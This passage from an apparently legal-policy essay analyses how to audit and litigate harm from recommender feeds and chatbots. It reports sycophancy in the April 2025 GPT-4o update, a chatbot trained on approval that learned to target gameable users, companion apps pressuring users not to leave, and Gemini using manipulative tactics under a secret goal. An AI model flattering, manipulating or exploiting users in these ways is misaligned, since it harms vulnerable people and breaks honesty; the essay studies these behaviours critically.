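The exposure test uses copied profiles, so the auditor can repeat it easily. In the last section's example, the usual feed selected 30 distressing videos per 100 and the altered feed selected 10. This gap of 20 is ten times the limit.

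In the harm test, which needs real volunteers, a platform should not pass just because a small trial found nothing. The measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% range for the true gap. Under this standard, the feed passes only if the whole range is below 2 points, and fails if the whole range is above 2. Otherwise the result is unresolved, and the platform has to pay for a larger trial.

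| Volunteers on each feed | Serious sleep loss, baseline | Serious sleep loss, usual feed | 95% range for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 5.5% | −3.9 to 4.9 points | Unresolved |
| 2,000 | 5% | 5.5% | −0.9 to 1.9 points | Pass |
| 2,000 | 5% | 9% | 2.4 to 5.6 points | Fail |

The exposure and harm tests can give different results. Bereaved people may get many more videos about loss because they want them, and sleep no worse for it. The feed would then fail the exposure test and pass the harm test. The harm result should prevail, and the platform could go back to its usual feed. Until then, every user would get the baseline, because the company shouldn't be told which users are vulnerable. Someone with no signs of vulnerability would probably notice little difference.

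### Could a platform game it?

A platform could try the same tricks the housing targets allow. An average gap of 2 videos per 100 across 1,000 people might come from 50 people who each get 40 extra per 100. The second exposure limit catches this because those 50 people are 5% of the group.

A more serious problem is that the company could close the gap by making the baseline worse, because the baseline is a version of the platform's own feed. If retraining raised the baseline from 10 distressing videos per 100 to 28, a feed with 30 would pass. The standard therefore also needs a fixed reference. For example, it could cap the baseline at 2 distressing videos per 100 above its level in the first test.

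The label "distressing" can also be gamed without anyone cheating. If engineers train the feed to pass the exposure test, it may learn to choose videos that fall just short of the label but keep people awake just as long. Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline replies that got past a filter. The auditor should keep the labels and the copied profiles secret from the company, and have people rate a fresh sample of videos every few months. The harm test is a further check because it doesn't use the labels.

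Unknown proxies are the hardest problem. If the baseline misses one, such as slow scrolling, both versions of the feed will exploit people who can't sleep, and the gap between them will be small. Adding a third group of volunteers, who get the unprofiled feed that Article 38 requires, could expose the omission. If the rate of serious sleep loss is 9% with the usual feed, 8.5% with the baseline and 5% without profiling, the auditor should look for a signal that the baseline has missed. But an unprofiled feed differs in many other ways, so this result should lead to an investigation, not an automatic failure.

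### Could the feed drift after passing?

Suppose the feed passes in January with a gap of 0.5 distressing videos per 100, and the gap then grows by 0.25 a week as the system adapts to new data. The gap reaches the limit after six weeks. A yearly audit would find a gap of 13.5 the following January, when the feed had been over the limit for 46 weeks. With weekly tests, the feed would fail in weeks 7 and 8, and the platform would have to switch to the baseline by week 9.

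Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a feed with no real problem failed 5% of its weekly tests by chance, it would have about a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. Requiring two failures in a row reduces this to about 11%, but leaves users exposed to a real problem for an extra week.

The volunteers also change. Someone newly bereaved in January may have recovered by autumn, while another volunteer may have developed insomnia. The research team would have to repeat the questionnaires and recruit new volunteers during the year, or the groups would gradually stop representing the people the standard is meant to protect.

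The 2-point limit would allow up to 18,000 extra cases of serious sleep loss on a platform with 45 million users, of whom 2% are vulnerable. Some people will find that too generous, but a limit of zero is impossible to verify. Even a limit of 0.2 points would require measuring the gap ten times as precisely, which would take about 100 times as many volunteers, or 200,000 on each feed. A regulator could start with a limit that a trial of realistic size can test and tighten it later. The Justice Department's agreement with Meta also phased in its targets.

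## Who must prove what, and who holds the data?

An auditor can test a feed if the platform cooperates, but in a lawsuit the platform is the defendant. It holds the logs, the results of its experiments, the training objective and any old versions of the model. The plaintiff usually has to prove the case, but she may have only her medical records and a download of her viewing history.

Delay makes this harder. Suppose the midnight feed harms a woman in March 2025 and her case reaches trial in 2028. By then the platform may have retrained the feed dozens of times, and her expert can't learn how the old version selected her videos by testing the current one. To test whether the old version responded to her sleeplessness, the expert would need that version, the data it had about her and the videos it could have chosen, but her viewing history contains only the videos it did choose.

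The law can make the company hand over evidence, or it can excuse the claimant from proving part of the case. American courts mostly make the company hand over evidence, while the EU's new product liability rules do both.

### Discovery and lost evidence in the United States

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, in proportion to the needs of the case, through a process called discovery. But a claimant usually has to survive an early challenge to her complaint first, so she must describe a plausible claim before she has seen the company's files.

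Discovery can be slow even for basic records. In the federal litigation over social media, users had to ask the court for preserved snapshots of their own accounts, according to *Case Management Order No. 14* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2026, school districts and states said they would seek sanctions against Meta for handing over 73,841 documents months after discovery had closed. Meta had earlier listed the documents as privileged, according to Law360's *In re*, a page that tracks the litigation. The page also reports that a New York judge criticised TikTok for failing to search for financial records, which could help show gain.

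Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. If it loses evidence because it didn't, and nobody can restore or replace that evidence, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can't tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable unless the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. So even a claimant who doesn't have to prove that the company intended to harm her may have to prove this intent to get that instruction. The rule also doesn't help her if the company overwrote an old model before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, or never measured the harm at all.

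The evidence claimants look for also depends on which claims a judge allows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerned a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that Section 230 or the First Amendment prevented school districts from basing their claims on several alleged defects, including the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement. The districts could still sue over others, such as weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. Claimants who can't win damages over a platform's ranking algorithm have less reason to have their experts study it, which may help explain why these cases have produced so little evidence about recommenders.

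### How judges screen expert evidence

A claimant who gets the data still needs an expert to interpret it, and a judge may refuse to let a jury hear that expert. Federal judges apply the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. They consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and how widely experts accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

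Under California's own test, judges exclude expert opinions that are speculative or that the expert's material doesn't support, but they may not choose between competing experts. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court applied this test to eleven experts before the trial there.

The companies mainly objected that nobody can separate the effects of a platform's features from those of the posts. Kuhl replied that these experts dealt with general causation, so they only had to show that a product can cause a type of harm. They did not have to show that it was the only cause or that it had injured a particular person. She wrote that juries often have to separate causes, as when a wrongfully dismissed employee becomes depressed while also going through a divorce. She added that many studies had found correlations between social media use and poor health regardless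 of what young people were viewing, which tended to suggest that design features were responsible.

Her last point is weak, because unhappy teenagers may use social media more in the first place. But Kuhl was deciding only whether a jury could hear the experts, and the companies could raise this problem in cross-examination.

She relied on two earlier California decisions. In one, an appeals court allowed experts to testify that diesel exhaust could have caused a railway worker's lymphoma, although no study had established that link. In the other, the court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had concluded from a single study that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. He admitted that the result could have been due to chance, and he had not considered other human studies that found no association. Under these decisions, an expert can draw a conclusion that no published study has established,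 but can't ignore studies that disagree with it.

*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) reports that Kuhl entirely excluded one of the plaintiffs' eleven experts, a Danish psychologist who gave no methodology for her opinions. Kuhl allowed another, Gary Goldfield, to rely on the companies' internal documents but not to testify that they "knew or should have known" that children were more vulnerable. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports that she barred the experts from discussing the companies' intentions. In a case about the midnight feed, an expert could likewise explain what the feed does to grieving users, but the claimant would need documents or testimony from employees to show what the company knew.

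The companies also argued that no studies isolate the effects of individual features, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) likewise criticises the science behind the verdicts. Few published experiments change one feature at a time and measure health. But a platform can run such an experiment much more easily than an injured teenager can, so it seems unfair to count the lack of one entirely against her.

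Companies can look for other causes of a claimant's symptoms. In April 2026 Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). This evidence is relevant because trauma can cause the same symptoms as a harmful feed. Admitting it also means claimants may have to discuss traumatic events in court.

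In the Breathitt case, Gonzalez Rogers allowed a jury to infer causation from circumstantial evidence if it pointed to a probable cause, not just a possible one. In March 2026 she excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. As a result, the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The companies settled before the trial.

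Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), a law firm's article that includes advice for defence lawyers, argues that the federal court was too lenient with the claimants' experts and that some courts leave questions of reliability to juries when judges should decide them. Other judges have been stricter. Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026) reports that the same federal district excluded experts who linked heavy metals in baby food to autism and ADHD. Winston & Strawn's *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping* reports that Judge Cote rejected an expert's analysis in litigation over the painkiller because it had not dealt fairly with a possible genetic explanation.

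A teenager's earlier depression raises the same problem in a case about a feed. An expert with a randomised experiment could deal with it much better than one with only surveys.

### What European regulators and researchers can obtain

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can see a platform's data without suing it. The Commission can demand documents, inspect offices, order access to databases and algorithms, and require explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for incorrect or misleading answers.

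The Commission can also order companies to preserve evidence. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender until the end of that year. A similar order that also covered the models themselves could solve the problem of replaced models. But injured users can't use these powers, and the Commission must protect companies' confidential information. A user may get little help from an investigation until the Commission publishes a decision.

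Researchers can also request non-public data under Article 40 of the Act by applying to the national regulator where the platform has its EU base. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative.

The detailed rules for this route took effect on 29 October 2025. The data researchers may request includes records of what users saw, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests, which could help them look for both dependence and gain. Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks and safeguards, not to help someone sue, though a claimant could cite their published findings.

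The Act also requires that researchers have access to public data, but that access has been poor. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Two months later it fined X, partly for failing to give researchers access. Even good access to public data would not show what a particular user saw.

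### A claim under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. It counts software as a product, including software that people use free of charge, and "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as an injury. It applies to products first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary national laws. Member states may not give consumers more or less protection than the directive does, except where it allows them a choice, such as whether claimants can recover non-material losses.

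Suppose a platform launches the midnight feed in the EU in January 2027. A sleepless widow uses it for several months, and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with depression. She can claim for the depression, but not for lost time or for a few bad nights that no doctor would treat as an illness.

She has to prove that the feed was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court considers how people can be expected to use the feed and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. She doesn't have to prove what the company intended or knew, or that it gained anything. The company might reply that the videos harmed her, not the feed, and a recital excludes information, such as the content of media files, from the definition of a product. She would answer that the software chose those videos because she was sleepless. If the videos' makers also contributed to the harm,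 this does not reduce the company's liability.

To get evidence from the company, she first has to show that her claim is plausible. Her viewing history, the psychiatrist's report and an audit with fake accounts might be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can require the company to present it in a form she can understand. The court can also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the model. The company can also demand relevant evidence from her, including her medical records.

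What she has to prove next depends on what the company does:

| Company's response | Consequence for her claim |
|---|---|
| Refuses to disclose relevant evidence | The court presumes that the feed is defective |
| Discloses a test showing that the feed harms sleepless users | She can use the test to prove the defect |
| Discloses everything, but the model is too complex to explain | The court must presume a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult and she shows that they are likely |
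| Deleted the old model before she complained | The company arguably isn't refusing to disclose anything, so she may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty |

The duty to disclose in the last row applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it doesn't clearly cover a model the company has deleted or a test it never ran.

The directive also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. She could argue that the feed broke the AI Act's manipulation ban, but proving that might be harder than proving the defect directly. The malfunction rule probably doesn't help her, because the feed did what its training rewarded. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if her damage is typical of that defect. Lost sleep may be typical of a feed that keeps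 people awake, but depression after a bereavement has another obvious cause.

The word "likely" in the rule about excessive difficulty could cause disputes. If it means more likely than not, the rule adds little where that is already the ordinary standard of proof. It would help claimants more in countries where a judge must be convinced, because they could win with evidence that wouldn't normally be enough.

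The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a well-designed trial in which sleepless users did no better on an altered feed. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own failure to look. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The company also can't escape liability by arguing that the feed learned the pattern after launch, if the defect lies in software it still controls.

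This directive doesn't help someone who sues for negligence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Negligence claims therefore depend largely on each country's rules.

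### Do presumptions turn correlation into liability?

Presumptions count uncertainty against the side that can most easily reduce it. A platform can preserve, test and change old models, which a user can't do. European courts reasoned similarly before the new directive. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's highest court allowed national courts to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

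The danger is that companies will pay for illnesses they did not cause. Depressed people may watch more videos at night even if the feed caused none of their depression, so a presumption based on that correlation alone would in effect make the platform compensate them regardless of the cause.

Even a reliable experiment can leave individual cases uncertain. In the earlier A/B test, 180 of the 2,000 vulnerable users with the new ranking suffered serious sleep loss, compared with 100 of the 2,000 with the old one. If the new ranking didn't prevent any cases, it caused 80 of the 180, so the chance that it caused any particular case is 80/180, or 44%. A claimant with no other evidence can't show that the ranking more likely than not harmed her, even though it harmed many people like her.

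Suppose each case is worth €10,000, so that the ranking did €800,000 of damage:

| Rule | Number paid | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claimant must show more than 50% | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| The court presumes causation for everyone | 180 | €10,000 | €1.8 million |
| Payment follows the probability | 180 | €4,444 | €800,000 |

The third rule makes the company pay the right total, but the 80 people it harmed get less than half their losses, and the other 100 get money for harm the company did not cause. Courts are usually reluctant to divide liability this way. Evidence about one person could sometimes avoid the problem, for example if a woman's sleep improves each time she switches to an unprofiled feed and worsens each time she switches back.

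A presumption of causation is easier to defend once someone has shown that the feed responds to vulnerability and harms the group. The directive comes close to this by requiring proof of a defect, or at least evidence that one is likely. It would be much harder to justify treating a correlation between night-time use and depression as proof of both the defect and the damage.

### The incentive not to study harm

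If a company's research can become evidence against it, the company may prefer not to do any. Suppose it faces a €100 million claim that has a 10% chance of success if nobody studies the feed. A damaging study would raise that chance to 60%, and a reassuring one would lower it to 5%. If both results are equally likely, the study raises the expected cost of the claim from €10 million to

0.5 × €60 million + 0.5 × €5 million = €32.5 million.

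This leaves out the benefits of finding a problem early and fixing it, but a manager focused on this year's budget might still cancel the study. The school districts allege that Meta made this kind of decision when it stopped Project Mercury after unwelcome results. Meta says it stopped the study because of problems with its method.

One solution would be to keep internal safety research out of court. American law already has a similar rule for repairs: under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that a product was defective. Extending this protection to research would remove companies' incentive to avoid doing it, but would also exclude the evidence that mattered most in New Mexico. A company could then find out that its feed was harming children, change nothing and keep the finding from a jury. In *Dowling v. American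 Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other reasons to carry them out.

A better solution is to make it expensive for platforms not to test for harm. Courts could presume harm whenever a large platform had not tested its feed. If this raised the claim's chance of success from 10% to 60%, the platform's expected cost would be €60 million without a study and €32.5 million with one. The EU's duty to assess systemic risks already creates some of this pressure. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that find a harmful pattern, report it and fix it promptly, while leaving injured users free to claim compensation.

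Such a presumption would need a minimum standard for the test. Otherwise a company could rebut the presumption with a test too small to detect the harm.

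## Can the same case be made against a chatbot?

Someone harmed by a chatbot usually starts with better evidence than someone harmed by a feed, because the conversation is on record and she may have described her troubles in it. The record makes it easier to prove what information the system had and how it responded, but it is still hard to prove that training taught the system to exploit people like her. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided that question in any of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

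### What changes when the system talks

Suppose a sleepless widow opens a chatbot at 2 a.m. instead of a feed. She writes that her husband died in March and that she can't face her sister's calls. The chatbot agrees that her sister sounds draining and asks to hear more about her husband, and she keeps chatting until 4 a.m.

The company can't claim that its system was responding to some harmless signal that happens to go with grief, because she mentioned the death herself. But showing that the chatbot's reply depends on her grief proves much less than it did for the feed, because any decent reply would depend on it, including a friend's. The case has to show that the chatbot uses what she said to keep her talking rather than to help her.

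The transcript also contains only one of the replies the widow might have received. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a tactful answer one night and a clinging one the next. An investigator therefore has to repeat the conversation many times. One way is to copy it up to the widow's "goodnight", make a second version in which her husband is away on a business trip instead of dead, and collect 500 replies to each. If the chatbot urged the user to stay in 40% of replies to the original and 25% of replies to the altered version, the gap would be about five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

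Outsiders can run this test without the company's logs if the company still offers the same model. The result would show dependence in the relevant direction, but not what the company gained or whether the extra conversation hurt anyone. A transcript also leaves out the company's hidden instructions to the model and the scores that similar replies received in training.

Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for a chatbot company, because the chatbot's words come from the company's own model and not from other users, although courts have hardly tested this. The company can still raise a free-speech defence.

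### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a commercial chatbot learning to please people too much is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began fully withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals, some of which score the model's replies for accuracy or safety and others for whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

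The new model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, "in ways that were not intended".

The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and most signs from a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. None of the tests required before release tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

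Gain has the best support of the three links. Approval was part of the objective, and the users who tried the model seemed to approve of it. But OpenAI published no figures, and its explanation was an early assessment of several changes made at once.

There is less evidence of harm. OpenAI acknowledged the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health, but it didn't report users' health outcomes. The withdrawal created an unusually good baseline, though, because the same service ran on two versions of the model within days. OpenAI could have compared how each version answered people who described a reckless plan or a delusion, for example.

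The weakest part of the case is dependence, meaning that the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently. The GPT-4o update changed the default personality of a service with 500 million weekly users, and it may have flattered everyone as readily as it flattered people with delusions. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. By contrast, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to single out the 2% of users who were gameable. The GPT-4o episode shows that a company can unintentionally make a chatbot worse for people, but it does not establish dependence.

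OpenAI's account is more useful as evidence of foreseeability. The company had discussed sycophancy beforehand and had heard its testers' doubts. Now that the account is public, no chatbot developer could easily claim that the danger of training on approval was unforeseeable.

### How companion apps respond to "goodbye"

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more if people talk for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The research team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of its members classified them by hand.

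Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and produced none, which suggests that companion apps can do without these tactics. Including Flourish lowers the overall figure to 31%.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange, with a different neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

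| Companion's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
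| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Promising "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest and put them off no more than a neutral goodbye did. A company might drop the cruder tactics because they drive customers away, but it would not have that reason to drop this one. An optimizer rewarded for both long conversations and returning customers would probably favour it.

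Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

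This is strong evidence of gain. But the harm was at most a minute or two of unwanted conversation, and nobody measured whether lonely people received more of these replies or found them harder to resist. The experiments also can't show that training produced the tactics, because the researchers inserted the replies themselves. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' behaviour came from optimisation, developers' instructions or something that emerged in training. On Character.ai, it could also come from users, who create the characters and may have written a jealous boyfriend to be clingy.

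A rule against such replies wouldn't require proof of how they arose. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends letting conversations end naturally and ensuring that the chatbot doesn't express jealousy or distress when a user leaves. An auditor could check for this by saying goodbye in a few hundred test conversations and reading the replies.

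### Controlled studies of manipulation in 2026

Google DeepMind researchers studied manipulation outside companion apps in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one option. In half of these conversations, they also instructed it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they instructed it not to deceive anyone.

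In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the secret goal. The secret goal alone therefore produced some manipulation that nobody had requested.

More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. On policy, both versions of the chatbot were more persuasive than the cards on several measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. The chatbot had its strongest effects on investment choices and its weakest on health. In the health experiments, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

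These results provide little evidence about what a chatbot learns from engagement or approval, because the researchers supplied the goal. They also didn't include a chatbot without a secret goal, so the comparison with cards can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of having a conversation. They did not test companionship or vulnerable groups, and they kept the stakes low for ethical reasons.

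Simulated users avoid the ethical problem. *CogManip* (2026) tests for psychological manipulation over many turns, using a language model in place of the human. But the DeepMind team found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than with real ones, which is a further reason to be cautious about results such as those of Williams and colleagues. *INTIMA* (2025), another benchmark, offers useful categories for classifying replies, including replies that isolate users from other people or prolong a conversation more than they need.

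To show that training created a tendency, researchers would have to run the same conversations through versions of a model from before and after an engagement or approval signal was added. OpenAI had a nearly suitable pair in April 2025, from before and after an update, but the update also changed several other things.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that she alleged he had become obsessed with the app's chatbots and sent them many messages expressing suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

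In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of the case to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia hadn't properly alleged outrageous conduct. The surviving claims included negligence and strict liability for a defective product, neither of which requires intent. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

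She also rejected part of the companies' free-speech defence. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, but that she accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive that output.

Conway decided only that the allegations could support a claim if they were true. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered Garcia's evidence, although Tech Justice Law, which represents her, still listed the case as active in February.

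### Raine v. OpenAI and later cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. They claim, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company's systems had detected his vulnerability, but a court may still ask whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

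OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

The referrals are evidence that safeguards worked at least some of the time, but they don't show that the other replies were harmless. Likewise, a few terrible replies wouldn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death. As in the cases over feeds, his earlier difficulties make causation harder to prove but don't rule it out.

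The GPT-4o update can't explain this case, because Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released it. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family also sued, died that July, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Both families therefore need evidence about how GPT-4o behaved when the update was not in use. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the Shamblin complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT isolated him and made him psychologically dependent on it.

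His family's case was one of seven filed in California on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers said OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If the lawyers can produce those warnings, they would be evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

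One later complaint comes closer to alleging dependence. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that the parents of a teenager who died of an overdose say GPT-4o used his history of drug use to shape its later answers. They also say that earlier versions had sometimes refused such questions, which suggests a baseline for comparison. An expert could test the allegation by asking the same questions with and without the stored history. But if the chatbot gave more detailed answers to someone who had often asked about drugs, it may have been personalizing its answers as it would for any other interest, with terrible results. The family would need evidence about the training to show that such answers earned a higher reward.

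In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the California cases, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to halt a separate wrongful-death case against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

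States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026 over allegedly unfair and deceptive practices (Frances and Pierre, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October complaints mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states could win on the safety claims without proving that the system exploited anyone.

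### Was ChatGPT trained for engagement?

OpenAI's published account supports a narrower claim than the states make. It describes training on approval of individual replies, not on the length of conversations. Approval and length can conflict, because a user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that ends the conversation.

But the company did consider "usage patterns" among its A/B test results before a release. If OpenAI repeatedly chose the version that people used more, it could select for engagement even though no reward signal measured engagement, much as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. To test this in court, plaintiffs would need the results for the versions OpenAI rejected as well as those it released.

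### Choice, safeguards and lonely users

Companies can point to real benefits. In an earlier study, based partly on a week of daily conversations, De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Taking a companion away can also hurt users. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users reported reactions resembling grief.

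This is a good argument against banning companions, but a weaker defence of those that make it hard to leave. The benefit comes from feeling heard, and Flourish's replies suggest that an app can offer conversation without doing this. Users could also improve on average while a minority are harmed, as in the A/B test of the feed.

User choice has similar limits. OpenAI promised to let people choose among several personalities and give feedback during conversations. Someone who finds flattery irritating can reduce it, but a lonely person may choose the personality that makes her most reliant on the chatbot.

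Changes to safeguards are easier to test than promises about choice. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. That protects children without the company having to work out which of them are vulnerable, but only if it can tell who is under 18.

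### What regulators have asked for

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It used its power to conduct studies, so it didn't have to allege that any company had broken the law.

The orders require the companies to explain how they make money from engagement, how they turn users' messages into replies, and how they test for harm before and after release. Full answers could be relevant to gain, dependence and harm, respectively. They could also show that a company had never tested for harm. But a study of this kind normally leads to a report, not a finding of liability, and the companies' confidential answers may never reach the families who are suing them.

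The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for testing before release. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation.

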